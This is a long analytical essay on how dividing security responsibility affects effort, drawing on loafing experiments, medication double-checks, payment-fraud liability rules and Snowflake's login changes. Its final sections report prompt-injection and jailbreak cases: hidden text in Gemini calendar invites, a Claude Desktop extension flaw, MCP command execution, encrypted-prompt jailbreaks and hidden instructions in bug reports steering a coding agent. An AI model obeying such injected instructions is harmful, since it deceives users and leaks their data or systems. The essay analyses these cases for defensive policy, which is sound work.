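If the robot's partners left its correct marks in place, person and robot together caught about 98 percent of the defects, compared with about 80 percent for people working alone. Loafing roughly doubled the number of defects that both missed, from 0.8 to 1.7 out of 96. A factory might not care about that increase, but an attacker can look for the emails that a filter misses and send more of them, so an employee who reviews mail after an AI filter needs to stay alert for those emails.

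### When teams work harder

*Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021) combined 622 comparisons between individual work and teamwork, with a total sample of 320,632, and found no overall effect on effort. Whether people worked harder or less hard in a team depended mainly on whether the team could do without their contribution and whether they could compare themselves with others. The chance that someone would evaluate their work also mattered. People who had worked less hard did not report it, so asking security staff whether they rely on another company's controls may reveal little.

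Working in a team can also increase effort. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues, in *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, analysed 302,576 individual and relay swims and found evidence of extra effort in teams. In a relay, nobody can make up for a missing leg, and every swimmer is timed. By contrast, when two companies run filters trained on the same attacks, each may think its own filter is dispensable, and a leak doesn't reveal which filter should have caught the email.

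The retailer's address rule is more like a leg of the relay, because no filter can replace it and anyone can check that it is on. Loafing is therefore a stronger argument against giving one filter two owners than against holding both the retailer and the cloud company responsible for leaks.

### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check some medicines before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that this works better than one nurse checking. Only three were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the other reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

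*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking. The second nurse reduced errors by 29 percent, much less than one would expect from a careful, independent check. We cannot tell from the figures whether the second nurse overlooked mistakes or the first made more of them because a colleague would check. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference was large enough to matter clinically.

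A double-check is independent if the second nurse works out the answer without hearing the first nurse's. If the first says which drug and dose to expect, the second may just confirm it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses often do not check independently, or skip the check when other work is pressing. Even a completed check can fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses had the chance to catch 29 errors during the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the error and did not notice it.

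How much double-checking helps seems to depend on the kind of error. NursingCenter (2019) summarises a study in which double-checking was better at catching a wrong vial, but its advantage in catching errors in weight-based doses was not statistically significant.

Surveys are harder to interpret. *Medical error in neonatal units* covers 89 Italian units. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year compared with units that double-checked everything. Units with no double-check did not differ significantly from units that double-checked everything. If double-checking explained the difference, units without it should have had the highest odds. Units that found many errors may have introduced checks in response, or may be more willing to report errors.

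The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit, replied to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. It agreed that good studies are scarce but still recommends double checks if hospitals use them judiciously. That recommendation is reasonable because the hospital evidence mostly concerns checks that were not independent. The evidence gives little reason to think that a second check makes patients less safe, but it strongly suggests that a rule requiring two signatures can result in much less checking than two independent checks would provide. A contract that made the cloud company and the retailer both "accountable" for an email filter could have the same result if the retailer's engineers only confirmed that the cloud company had tested the filter.

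### Games with a weakest link or a best shot

One good check is enough to catch a defect or a wrong dose. But when security depends on the least careful company, a second party cannot make up for the first one's lapses. Laboratory games suggest that effort can fall in this situation too, but for a different reason.

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of 14 to 16 students repeatedly chose a number from 1 to 7. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own number. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1.

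Nobody could profit by free riding, but a player who chose an effort of 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Many players started high, but within ten rounds most had dropped to 1, and protection collapsed along with effort. Pairs that stayed together mostly reached 7.

Later experiments raised effort in larger groups. Weber (2006) started with pairs and slowly added players who had seen the earlier results, which kept effort higher than in groups that were large from the start. Effort also rose when Blume and Ortmann (2007) let players announce their intentions before choosing. A cloud company and a retailer with a long contract resemble the stable pairs. A developer whose model's reputation depends on the least careful of thousands of retailers is closer to the large groups. Telling each retailer that it alone is responsible for its own agent would not assure it that the others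 are careful.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested best-shot and weakest-link games with two players. In the best-shot game, only the larger contribution counted. If one player moved first and gave nothing, the other earned the most by providing four units, which left the first with $3.70 and the second with 42 cents. Play moved towards this result. In the weakest-link game, where only the smaller contribution counted, pairs came close to the best outcome.

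The free riding in the best-shot game was extreme, but it hardly reduced the total. A person alone would also have provided four units, so the first player withheld only effort that would have been wasted. However, the two players in the laboratory had the same costs. If the cloud company could leave a job to a retailer that does it worse, as in Cornes and Hartley's analysis, protection would fall.

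### When everyone can see who slacks

If people put in less effort because nobody can trace their work, tracing it should help, as individual feedback did for Cymek's pairs. But in *Personal accountability and cooperation in teams*, Sonntag and Zizzo found a setting where output was lower when effort was more traceable.

One experiment put 180 people, mainly university students, into groups of four. On each of nine days over three weeks, each person could complete up to 20 small decoding tasks online. The group earned £1 for every recorded task and split the money equally. Each day there was a 50 percent chance that a random number from 0 to 20 would replace a person's real total, so a completed task earned the worker 12.5 pence on average.

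Everyone saw the number recorded for each member, but only some groups also learned which numbers reflected real work and which were random.

| Did members learn which numbers were real? | Tasks a day, all nine days | First three days | Last three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 5.0 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Never | 6.5 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Only if they paid a penny | 8.3 | 9.6 | 7.1 |

In a simple comparison, the difference between groups that always knew and groups that never knew was not statistically significant, but the difference in how quickly effort declined was. Groups that always knew lost about 0.9 tasks a day, roughly twice as much as the others. Each task counted separately towards the total, so nobody's work made up for anyone else's.

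Sonntag and Zizzo attribute this to many people cooperating only as long as others do. People can put a colleague's low number down to bad luck if it might be random. But if they are certain the number is real, they know the colleague did little, and they can respond only by doing less themselves. Others then see this and do less too, so effort keeps falling.

Groups whose members could pay a penny for information about each other's work did best, although members bought it only 7 times out of a possible 540. Sonntag and Zizzo suggest that people kept working because a colleague might look. These groups' advantage over groups that never received the information was significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants.

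These results do not show that naming an owner lowers effort. All four members shared the earnings equally, nobody set a standard, and a person who did nothing lost no more than the others. An owner whose contract included penalties would be in a different position. Cymek's participants worked harder when they expected feedback, and they did not have to watch a partner slack day after day. Sonntag and Zizzo cite an experiment by Corgnet and colleagues in which people produced more when they knew their peers could watch them.

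The risk is greatest if companies publish who has neglected which controls and those named face no consequences. A developer that learns that most retailers never restrict their agents may see little point in being the only careful party. The same report could have the opposite effect if retailers that failed an inspection faced a penalty.

### From people to companies

Most of these experiments used students who were paid the same whatever they found. A company can lose customers or pay damages, and it can write a supplier's duties into a contract. These pressures should reduce loafing, provided that the contract measures what each company does. If it measures only leaks, the companies are in the same position as Cymek's pairs, who knew that only their combined result counted.

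Loafing could also be worse at work than in a laboratory. Cymek noted that participants may try harder because they feel observed. The sessions were also short, whereas a security team may watch a filter for years without seeing a successful attack. Over 48 minutes at the simulated plant, people with a partner checked slightly less as time went on, while people alone checked slightly more.

Research on remote teams gives reason not to assume that results from loafing experiments carry over to organisations. *The impact of virtuality on team effectiveness in organizational and non‐organizational teams*, a meta-analysis, found that working remotely made teams less effective in studies outside organisations, but largely not in studies inside them. The difference was explained by the use of undergraduate participants, short-lived teams and laboratory settings. Most of the loafing experiments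 share these features, although they were designed to answer a different question.

Companies also cut back in ways that participants could not. Participants who got bored inspecting images still had to sit in front of them until the end, whereas a retailer that trusts the cloud company's filter can cancel its own and spend the money on something else. This decision is closer to the calculation in Cheng's model than to a lapse of attention, and it could remove the second check altogether.

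Giving the filter to one company would not end loafing inside that company. If two of its engineers review the same changes, each may count on the other, and only the company can arrange for them to work independently or give them separate feedback. One advantage of a second company is that its engineers can test the filter without knowing what the first team concluded. None of these experiments compared one accountable company with two, so they don't show how often companies would run this independent test and how often they would cancel it.

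## What happened when losses were moved between layers in payments, cloud and software

Courts, regulators and industry bodies have sometimes changed which party pays for a loss. These changes are the closest real-world tests of whether moving responsibility between layers changes how much safety effort each layer makes. The tests are rough because a new rule usually applied to every company at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

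### Disputed cash withdrawals

When a customer denies making a cash machine withdrawal, either the bank or the customer bears the loss. In one American case, the bank's expert said the customer must have made the withdrawal, but the court believed her. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed electronic transactions unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. British courts in the early 1990s demanded less of banks, which denied that their systems could be at fault and told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives had robbed them.

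In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson surveyed failures in retail banking systems and found that most frauds resulted from implementation errors and management failures, and few from code-breaking or other technical attacks. Customers could keep their PINs secret, but only the banks could correct these errors. British practice therefore left the losses with customers, who were least able to prevent them.

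After the American rule took effect, many American banks installed video cameras in their cash machines. The cameras gave them evidence of who had made a withdrawal, which they needed to refuse a refund. British banks could usually refuse a refund without such evidence.

The American rule is a good example of sole responsibility working well. The bank ran the system, kept the records and paid for nearly every loss it could not explain, so nobody had to divide the blame. But British customers also bore their losses alone, so the benefit came from assigning losses to the right party. The cameras are only modest evidence that banks made more effort, since banks may also have wanted them to deter robbers. The cameras also do not show how far fraud fell.

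Security spending is a poor measure of effort here. Anderson argued in *Liability and Computer Security* that many security systems serve to shed liability at least as much as to reduce risk. A British bank could buy an impressive PIN system mainly to persuade a judge that the customer must be to blame. Anderson saw the same thing inside organisations, where a department could protect itself by showing that it had done everything the auditors asked.

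### Chip cards and the weaker side

The magnetic stripe on a payment card gives a shop the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip generates a new code for each payment. This only helps if the bank has put a chip in the card and the shop has a terminal that can read it, so either one can leave the payment unprotected.

American banks used to pay for counterfeit card fraud in shops. In 2011 and 2012, the card networks announced that from 1 October 2015 a shop would pay if it lacked the terminal to read a customer's chip card. The Chicago Fed's *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (2015) summarised the rule as placing the loss on whichever side still relied on the magnetic stripe.

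| Chip in the card? | Chip terminal in the shop? | Who pays for a counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Bank |
| Yes | No | Shop |
| No | Yes | Bank |
| Yes | Yes | Bank |

This is close to the negligence rule that Varian proposed for a weakest link. It also addresses the risk that each side waits for the other. If neither had upgraded, the bank paid, so it could avoid the loss by issuing chip cards even before the shops were ready. Once customers carried those cards, any shop without a chip terminal was liable for the loss.

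Card issuers and shops both upgraded quickly. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed reports that payments made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from under 5 percent of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022, excluding prepaid cards. According to Digital Transactions, a trade magazine, the industry spent an estimated $10.5 billion preparing for the change in 2015, and shops paid most of it. Some other countries had begun moving to chips in the 2000s, often because of government initiatives or mandates, so American shops might have switched eventually anyway. The industry's own deadline still seems the most likely reason for the rapid change after 2015.

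Fraud did not fall as much as this effort might suggest. Hayashi compared two kinds of debit card network. One kind grew out of cash machines and traditionally asks for a PIN. The other, which includes Visa and Mastercard, traditionally relied on signatures and stopped requiring them in 2018. The table gives losses per $10,000 of in-person spending.

| Type of fraud | Network | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
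| Counterfeit card | PIN | $3.20 | $1.70 |
| Counterfeit card | Signature | $9.00 | $9.10 |
| Lost or stolen card | PIN | $1.10 | $1.60 |
| Lost or stolen card | Signature | $1.60 | $4.50 |

Counterfeit fraud on the signature networks fell to $6.60 by 2017 and then returned to its old level. Hayashi suspects that criminals got around the chip. They can copy a card's stripe with a hidden device, put the data on a counterfeit card with a deliberately damaged chip, and use it in a shop. Although the upgrade had strengthened both sides, a terminal that cannot read the chip may still accept the less secure stripe.

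A chip card also needs a PIN to stop a thief from using it. The signature networks used chips to decide who should pay for fraud but did not require PINs. Australia and France, where counterfeit fraud cost only about 10 cents per $10,000 in 2021, also had lower losses from lost and stolen cards.

Early figures were more favorable. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016) reported that counterfeit fraud costs fell by 54 percent in a year at shops that had finished or nearly finished switching. But counterfeiters could move to shops that had not switched, so this figure does not measure how much fraud the industry prevented. Hayashi found no significant increase in online debit card fraud, and the Kansas City Fed's later analysis suggests that criminals had little reason to move online because they could still use counterfeit cards in person.

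The rule did move losses. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, found that shops soon bore a significantly higher share of them. By 2021, shops on the signature networks were losing $7.90 per $10,000 of in-person spending and banks $4.30. Cardholders were losing another $2.50, although their legal protection had not changed. Hayashi could not explain the cardholders' losses, but cardholders may have become slower to report stolen cards, or banks stricter about refunds.

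Banks and shops each had sole responsibility for their own half of the upgrade, and both put in a great deal of effort without any obvious free riding. But that effort went into the one thing the rule tested. A thief could still use a card with a broken chip even when the bank and the shop had both done their part.

### Splitting the cost of payment scams

Britain's recent rule on payment scams is a more direct test of shared responsibility. In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer, perhaps for a holiday flat that doesn't exist. The victim's bank can spot the unusual payment and delay it. The receiving bank can refuse to open accounts for criminals, or freeze the money before they move it on.

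Until October 2024, many large banks followed a voluntary code under which a scam victim's bank often refunded the customer. The receiving bank generally paid nothing. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) then required refunds of up to £85,000 for eligible victims and split the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, examined the first year of this requirement.

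The table shows each party's share of the loss from a £100 scam. The first two rows use average refund rates from 2023, and the last assumes the victim qualifies for a full refund.

| Rule | Sending bank | Receiving bank | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, sending bank follows the code | £68 | £0 | £32 |
| Before, sending bank outside the code | £17 | £0 | £83 |
| Since October 2024 | £50 | £50 | £0 |

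If banks respond only to what they have to pay, those outside the code should have done more to stop outgoing scams, and every bank should have done more to stop incoming ones. Banks in the code, however, bore a smaller share of the loss on outgoing scams than before, so by Holmstrom's reasoning they might have done less to stop these scams and relied on the receiving bank.

### Whether the sending banks cut back

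The first two predictions held up fairly well. Six of the 12 firms outside the code reported introducing or changing payment delays, compared with two of the 11 inside it. One firm outside the code told Frontier Economics that its annual losses could have risen from a small amount to £15 million or £20 million. After a review led by its chief executive, the firm added new fraud-detection models, held suspicious payments for investigation and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast, although the forecast may have been too high.

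There was little sign of the cutback. A large bank in the code said that it kept to the improvements it had already planned for its controls on outgoing payments. It also introduced a new system for monitoring incoming payments, and said that the equal split had made that spending easier to justify internally. Without the rule, it said, it would not have made major changes to its controls on incoming payments while another large programme was under way.

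This is some of the best evidence against the idea that sharing responsibility must lower effort, but it has limits. Banks have a reason to tell a regulator's consultants that they care about customers regardless of the law. Projects already under way may also hide a cutback that would appear only when a bank sets its next budget. Another bank in the code said it had to be more vigilant when other firms did less, which fits Tsoy's picture of companies topping up one another's efforts. Such a bank might cut back when other firms do more.

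The rule did less to improve work that banks have to do together. Frontier Economics heard that coordination on individual cases had improved, but banks still struggled to share data quickly enough to stop fraud. Sharing data helps little until many firms join, and a small firm may pay more to join than it gains. One small firm complained that the criminals it blocked opened accounts elsewhere. Some large banks were reluctant to investigate small claims that the receiving firm wanted to examine before it paid its half.

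Victims could also have become less careful once they expected refunds. Firms rejected only about 3 percent of claims for lack of care. This is weak evidence that refunds didn't make people less careful, because firms found the lack-of-care exception hard to use and only 24 percent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy.

### How much of the fall in fraud was due to the rule

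Frontier Economics estimated that monthly losses were 21 percent lower in the first year of the rule than in the last nine months of 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116. The comparison leaves out January to September 2024, when banks were preparing for the rule, and adjusts for a yearly peak in summer.

The firms with the worst records improved most. Among the five with the highest rates of incoming fraud, the rate fell by between 52 and 94 percent. Among the five with the lowest, it fell by at most 23 percent, and at some it did not fall. This pattern fits the new incentives, since a firm that received many scam payments now had much more to pay. But a firm with unusually high fraud in one period will often have less in the next by chance, and firms with poor controls had the most room to improve. The PSR attributed the whole £73 million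 to the policy when it announced the results, while Frontier Economics said only that the policy was at least partly responsible.

The trend also depends on how scams are dated. Frontier Economics used the day of the payment, while UK Finance, the banks' trade association, uses the day a bank closes the claim. UK Finance's figure for domestic consumer scams over the same payment system rose from £384 million in 2024 to £461 million in 2025. Frontier Economics explained that victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the rule. Those delays cannot fully explain the rise, because even without investment scams, UK Finance's total was 21 percent higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. The main estimate also leaves out scams that victims took more than six months to report, so later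 data may change it.

Some criminals probably moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Reported losses from scams involving payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, though nobody knows how much of that increase the rule caused.

The firms' other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. Their total refunds stayed about the same, because losses fell while the share refunded rose. Frontier Economics' main estimate is that the benefits exceed the costs by £17 million to £29 million a year. The result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million if one also counts a likely fall in scams that victims have yet to report and attributes all of the increase in scams abroad to the rule. Frontier Economics still expected a net gain, because it thought fraud would otherwise have grown.

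More recent figures cover refunds rather than prevention. The PSR (2026) reports that firms returned £316 million, 88 percent of the money lost in eligible claims, between 7 October 2024 and 31 March 2026. They refunded £72.6 million in the first three months of 2026, the most in any quarter so far. Higher refunds help victims, but they could reflect either more fraud or more generous treatment of claims.

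Even if the rule caused the whole fall, splitting the loss may not have been the reason. The rule also moved losses from victims to banks, which alone would have given many firms a new reason to act. The clearest evidence for separating these effects comes from the banks in the code, which were already paying for most of their customers' losses. For them, the rule mainly changed who paid for which payments, and their incoming controls improved.

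### What the earlier British rules got right

The voluntary code had made the sending bank almost solely responsible, and it seems to have worked reasonably well. In 2023, average scam losses on transactions it covered were just over a quarter of those on other transactions. Its members also refunded far more of their customers' losses.

The comparison overstates the code's effect, because banks chose whether to join. Members generally had lower rates of incoming fraud as well, although the code did not make them pay for it, so they were probably more careful banks to begin with. Still, their record is hard to reconcile with the idea that a sending bank will do a poor job unless the receiving bank pays too. The code's clearest weakness was that nobody paid when a bank let criminals open accounts.

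From October 2023, the PSR also named firms publicly, publishing fraud and refund figures for the 14 largest banking groups and some figures for smaller firms that received a lot of scam money. Banks used the results to compare themselves with rivals, and a few small firms worried about bad publicity, but most said the figures had not led them to take specific action. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that customers left the banks that did badly. A CoSAI-style table likewise identifies the responsible party without making it pay, so the table alone will not change much if AI companies respond as the banks did.

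### When the provider changes the default

Cloud companies have taken over a security decision from their customers without taking on the losses. Snowflake stores and analyses data for other businesses. It had long let customers decide whether to require multi-factor login, which asks employees for a second proof of identity as well as a password. In 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to take data from the accounts of many customers that had not turned it on.

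Customers could have prevented this by changing a setting, but Snowflake could have prevented it for all of them at once. Later that year, Snowflake announced that multi-factor login would be the default in new accounts from October 2024, and that it would block password-only sign-ins by November 2025.

The change took longer than planned. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* set out a schedule with three stages:

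- From September 2025 to January 2026, everyone who used a password to log in to Snowflake's own web interface would need a second factor.
- From May to July 2026, the requirement would extend to new users of other tools that connect to Snowflake.
- From August to October 2026, it would cover all remaining human users, and automated programs would no longer be able to log in with passwords.

Snowflake moved the last deadline from August to October after customers complained that the timetable was too complicated. It also exempted trial accounts. Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026) describes a tool that finds users who do not meet the new requirements but also lets customers extend their deadlines.

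When Snowflake took over this decision, its customers did more, which is the opposite of crowding out. Their employees had to set up a second factor, and their engineers had to replace old passwords in automated programs. This also explains some of the resistance, since Snowflake could change the rule centrally but customers had to do much of the work.

The thefts gave Snowflake an obvious reason to act, although it described the change as part of a public security pledge to the US government's cybersecurity agency. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (March 2026) also cited industry data showing that misused login details were the most common route to unauthorised access. The schedule does not make Snowflake pay for later thefts. A second factor should make stolen passwords much less useful, but no figures show how many thefts the change has prevented.

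Microsoft had already done something similar with its "security defaults", which turn on multi-factor login for new business customers unless an administrator switches them off. In both cases, the customer previously had sole responsibility for the setting, at least formally, and many customers never changed it. Giving the decision to the provider worked better because one company could make it for thousands of others, most of which had the same need.

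### Software makers and the people who install updates

Making providers pay for every loss can go too far. August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, used an economic model to compare three policies. The first makes a vendor pay for users' losses from zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a fix. The second makes the vendor pay part of what users spend on installing fixes. The third sets a minimum security standard for the software.

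Users matter in the model because an attack can spread from one to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that installing a fix costs a company $400 in staff time and testing. The fix saves the company $300 in expected losses and saves other users another $300. The company doesn't install it, even though the total savings are $600. If the vendor pays $150 towards the work, the company's cost falls to $250 and it installs the fix.

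Making the vendor pay for losses works less well. The vendor may invest more in security, but it can also reduce what it owes by raising the price so that fewer people use the software. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, Terrence August's summary of the research, reports that this policy mostly lowers welfare (the total benefit to vendor and users after costs), even when the vendor can respond by making the software safer. Lower welfare does not necessarily mean more successful attacks, because software with fewer users has fewer victims.

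August recommends minimum standards when zero-day attacks are unlikely, since vendors then have too little reason to write secure software. When such attacks are likely, he recommends sharing the cost of fixes. A vendor can check whether customers have installed a fix, so it could share the cost by giving a discount to those who agree to install fixes promptly.

British banks had a similar incentive to limit use. Some blocked or restricted payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and Frontier Economics found that stronger controls made some payments slower or more awkward. But use of the main payment system kept growing. Banks may have been less able to turn business away than a software vendor, or the refunds may have been too small to matter to most of them. For most firms with usable data, the annual refund bill fell or rose by less than 0.5 percent of revenue.

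### Which cases resemble AI products

The British scam rule is the closest match for the case of the retailer whose agent emails out customer records. In both cases, an outsider deceives a person or an agent that has permission to send money or data. One company can question the transfer, and another can control where it goes. The banks' experience suggests that the cloud company and the retailer could share the cost of a leak without either dropping its controls, at least at first.

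Banks have advantages that AI companies lack, however. Most banks both send and receive payments, so they understand both sides. Their losses are measured in pounds, while the harm from a leaked address is hard to measure. The equal split also leaves out the social media and telecoms companies where many scams begin. Some people who spoke to Frontier Economics thought these were among the firms best placed to help. A rule that split AI losses between the cloud company and the retailer could similarly leave out the model developer.

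The chip-card rule fits controls that work only if two companies each do their part. A developer can train its model to distrust material from strangers, but the training helps less if the retailer's software mixes a stranger's email with the retailer's own instructions. A contract could make the retailer pay for a leak if the developer had provided a way to keep the two separate and the retailer had not used it. The card networks could impose their rule because they had agreements covering both banks and shops. The nearest equivalent to a card network is probably a cloud company that sells several developers' models to many retailers.

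Criminals can damage a card's chip so that a terminal reads the magnetic stripe instead. A similar fallback occurred in Anthropic's coding test, where attacks succeeded only when a safety filter passed the request to an older, weaker model. A rule that checked whether each company had installed the required protection would have missed both problems.

Cash machines are a better guide to who should have to prove what happened. Customers whose data leaks cannot inspect a filter's logs or test a model, and the retailer may have much the same problem if its suppliers keep the relevant records. Putting the burden of proof on the company that holds those records would give it a reason to keep good ones, as the American rule gave banks a reason to install cameras.

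Snowflake's change is the easiest to copy. A cloud company could limit every new email agent to replying to the person who wrote in, and let the retailer loosen that limit. But the right limits for an agent depend on its job, whereas almost any business can use a second login factor. Customers who have to switch off one limit may also switch off others.

None of these cases is much of a guide to jailbreaks, because the victims of a jailbreak are often strangers to all the companies involved. In payments, a scam victim can claim from a bank, and a shop with an old terminal is billed for card fraud. Unless the law makes some company pay for the harm from a jailbreak, there is no loss to move between the layers.

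## What AI companies do when responsibility is divided

When a researcher reports a weakness in an AI product, the company can fix it or decide that someone else is responsible for it. These decisions are the most direct evidence of whether AI companies leave safety work to other layers. In 2025 and 2026, several companies declined to fix a reported weakness, and some said that their users or the developers who build on their products were responsible. Some of the same companies have also fixed weaknesses and built protections that no law clearly required.

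### Weaknesses that companies declined to fix

Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, found that Google's assistant Gemini read and acted on text that users could not see. In his account, *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, hidden text in a calendar invitation changed what Gemini told the user about a meeting, including who had organised it, even if the user had not accepted the invitation. According to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*, he reported this to Google on 18 September 2025, and Google replied that it would take no action.

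BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reason for not fixing the flaw, which was that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it tricks a person instead of breaking into a system. Google added that a change would not make its users less prone to such attacks. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* took this to mean that the end user is responsible.

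Google left this weakness to its users, who can do little about text they cannot see. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the same attack in FireTail's tests, so a company can prevent it. Google also supplied the model, the platform and the application, so it did not need another company to act.

In a February 2026 case, Anthropic had a better argument for relying on the user. The security company LayerX found that a malicious calendar event could let an attacker take over the computer of someone using Claude Desktop's extensions, which connect the model to other programs. LayerX reported in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that the flaw has the highest possible severity score and that Anthropic "decided not to fix it at this time". Anthropic explained that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity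 Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*.

Users choose which extensions to install, but to avoid the risk they would have had to realise that a harmless calendar extension becomes dangerous when installed alongside one that can run commands. CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not dispute the facts. The disagreement was over whether AI companies should ship secure settings or customers' security chiefs should choose their own.

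### One weakness, several companies

A third case involved more of the supply chain. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard, created by Anthropic, for connecting models to tools and data. The security company OX Security found that products using one part of MCP could let attackers run commands on other people's computers, and it contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post, quotes the replies from Anthropic and others:

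- Anthropic wrote that the behaviour was an explicit part of how this kind of connection works and that the design was "a secure default".
- The makers of FastMCP, a tool for building MCP software, did not consider it a vulnerability because their product followed the MCP specification.
- LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for building agents, replied that the application's author must check input from untrusted sources.

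OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* adds that Anthropic considered developers responsible for cleaning the input. That is OX's summary, and the statement that flyingpenguin quotes does not mention developers. Still, FastMCP's makers deferred to a specification that Anthropic declined to change, and LangChain deferred to the companies that use its toolkit. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the work to whoever builds the application.

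Some of those builders did the work, and SecurityWeek reported that OX's disclosures led to more than ten patches for serious flaws, while the design stayed the same. This resembles Tsoy's analysis, in which firms replace safety work that their supplier leaves out, and each pays to solve the same problem. But many builders, unlike the firms in that analysis, did not replace the missing work, and OX found 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet. OX sells a product that detects these configurations, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Anthropic may also have had a good reason not to change a design that many products already depend on.

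### How much the refusals prove

*We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a Security Boulevard article by someone at a security company, claims that AI companies "almost universally" disclaimed responsibility when the security company's researchers sent them reports. The AI companies accepted responsibility for the model but put prompt injection, browser flaws and user error outside the scope of their security programmes. The article gives no count of reports or replies. Refusals also attract more attention than fixes, since researchers have less to complain about when their reports lead to quick patches.

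CoSAI's framework cannot have caused the refusals over Gemini, Claude Desktop and MCP, because the companies replied before CoSAI's board approved it in May 2026. The refusals show what companies do when each decides for itself where its responsibility ends. Whether a table of owners would have prevented the argument over MCP, as a supporter of exclusive accountability could claim, depends on who fills in the table. A table that listed input checking under "application developer", as CoSAI's does for many similar controls, would have confirmed the refusals.

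AI companies sometimes do not reply when researchers report a flaw. According to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, researchers at Adversa AI told xAI about a jailbreak on 3 June 2026, tried twice more in August and had heard nothing when the article appeared. In July, a researcher at the security company Mindgard disclosed an unfixed flaw in the coding tool Cursor in a post titled *Cursor 0day*, arguing that publicity was the only protection left. A company that does not reply may have expected somebody else to act, disagreed about the danger or been disorganised.

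### What Google fixes and what it leaves

Google's record is mixed. Gemini used to display images and links in ways that let an attacker extract private data, but Tenable's *The Trifecta* notes that Google had since blocked those methods. Researchers at the security firm SafeBreach (2026) found that Google had also stopped a hidden instruction from immediately activating an unrelated agent, so they had to find a slower way around the restriction. Microsoft's fix for Copilot Studio, which took about two months, was similar.

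In these cases, the model could leak data or take an action, whereas the invisible text in the calendar invitation mainly caused Gemini to give its user false information. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, an earlier version of its terms for paying researchers, made a similar distinction by covering hidden injections that changed a victim's account and excluding jailbreaks in which users obtained forbidden content in their own sessions. Google's decisions therefore seem to depend on the type of harm at least as much as on whether another party could prevent it. That distinction is hard to defend for an assistant that can read email, because a user who believes a false message may act on it.

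Google updated its AI bug bounty rewards in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems were outside the programme's scope, although Google still encouraged researchers to report them. Adversa AI said it could not disclose its jailbreak to Google for this reason. Adversa could presumably have reported it through another channel without a reward, but a company will probably receive fewer reports of problems it doesn't pay for. A company's own incentives are probably also weakest for jailbreaks.

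### Agents whose builders relied on others

Replies to outside researchers reveal little about why a product had a weakness. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research had better access for *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). In 2025 they attacked two commercial agent products with the owners' knowledge, then asked the development teams what protection had been in place.

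One product was an assistant that proposed software fixes. Anyone could describe a bug, and the assistant started work when the software's owner tagged the description. The product's team argued that an owner who did so was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But an attacker could hide instructions in the description, so that the assistant read them but the owner saw only an ordinary bug report.

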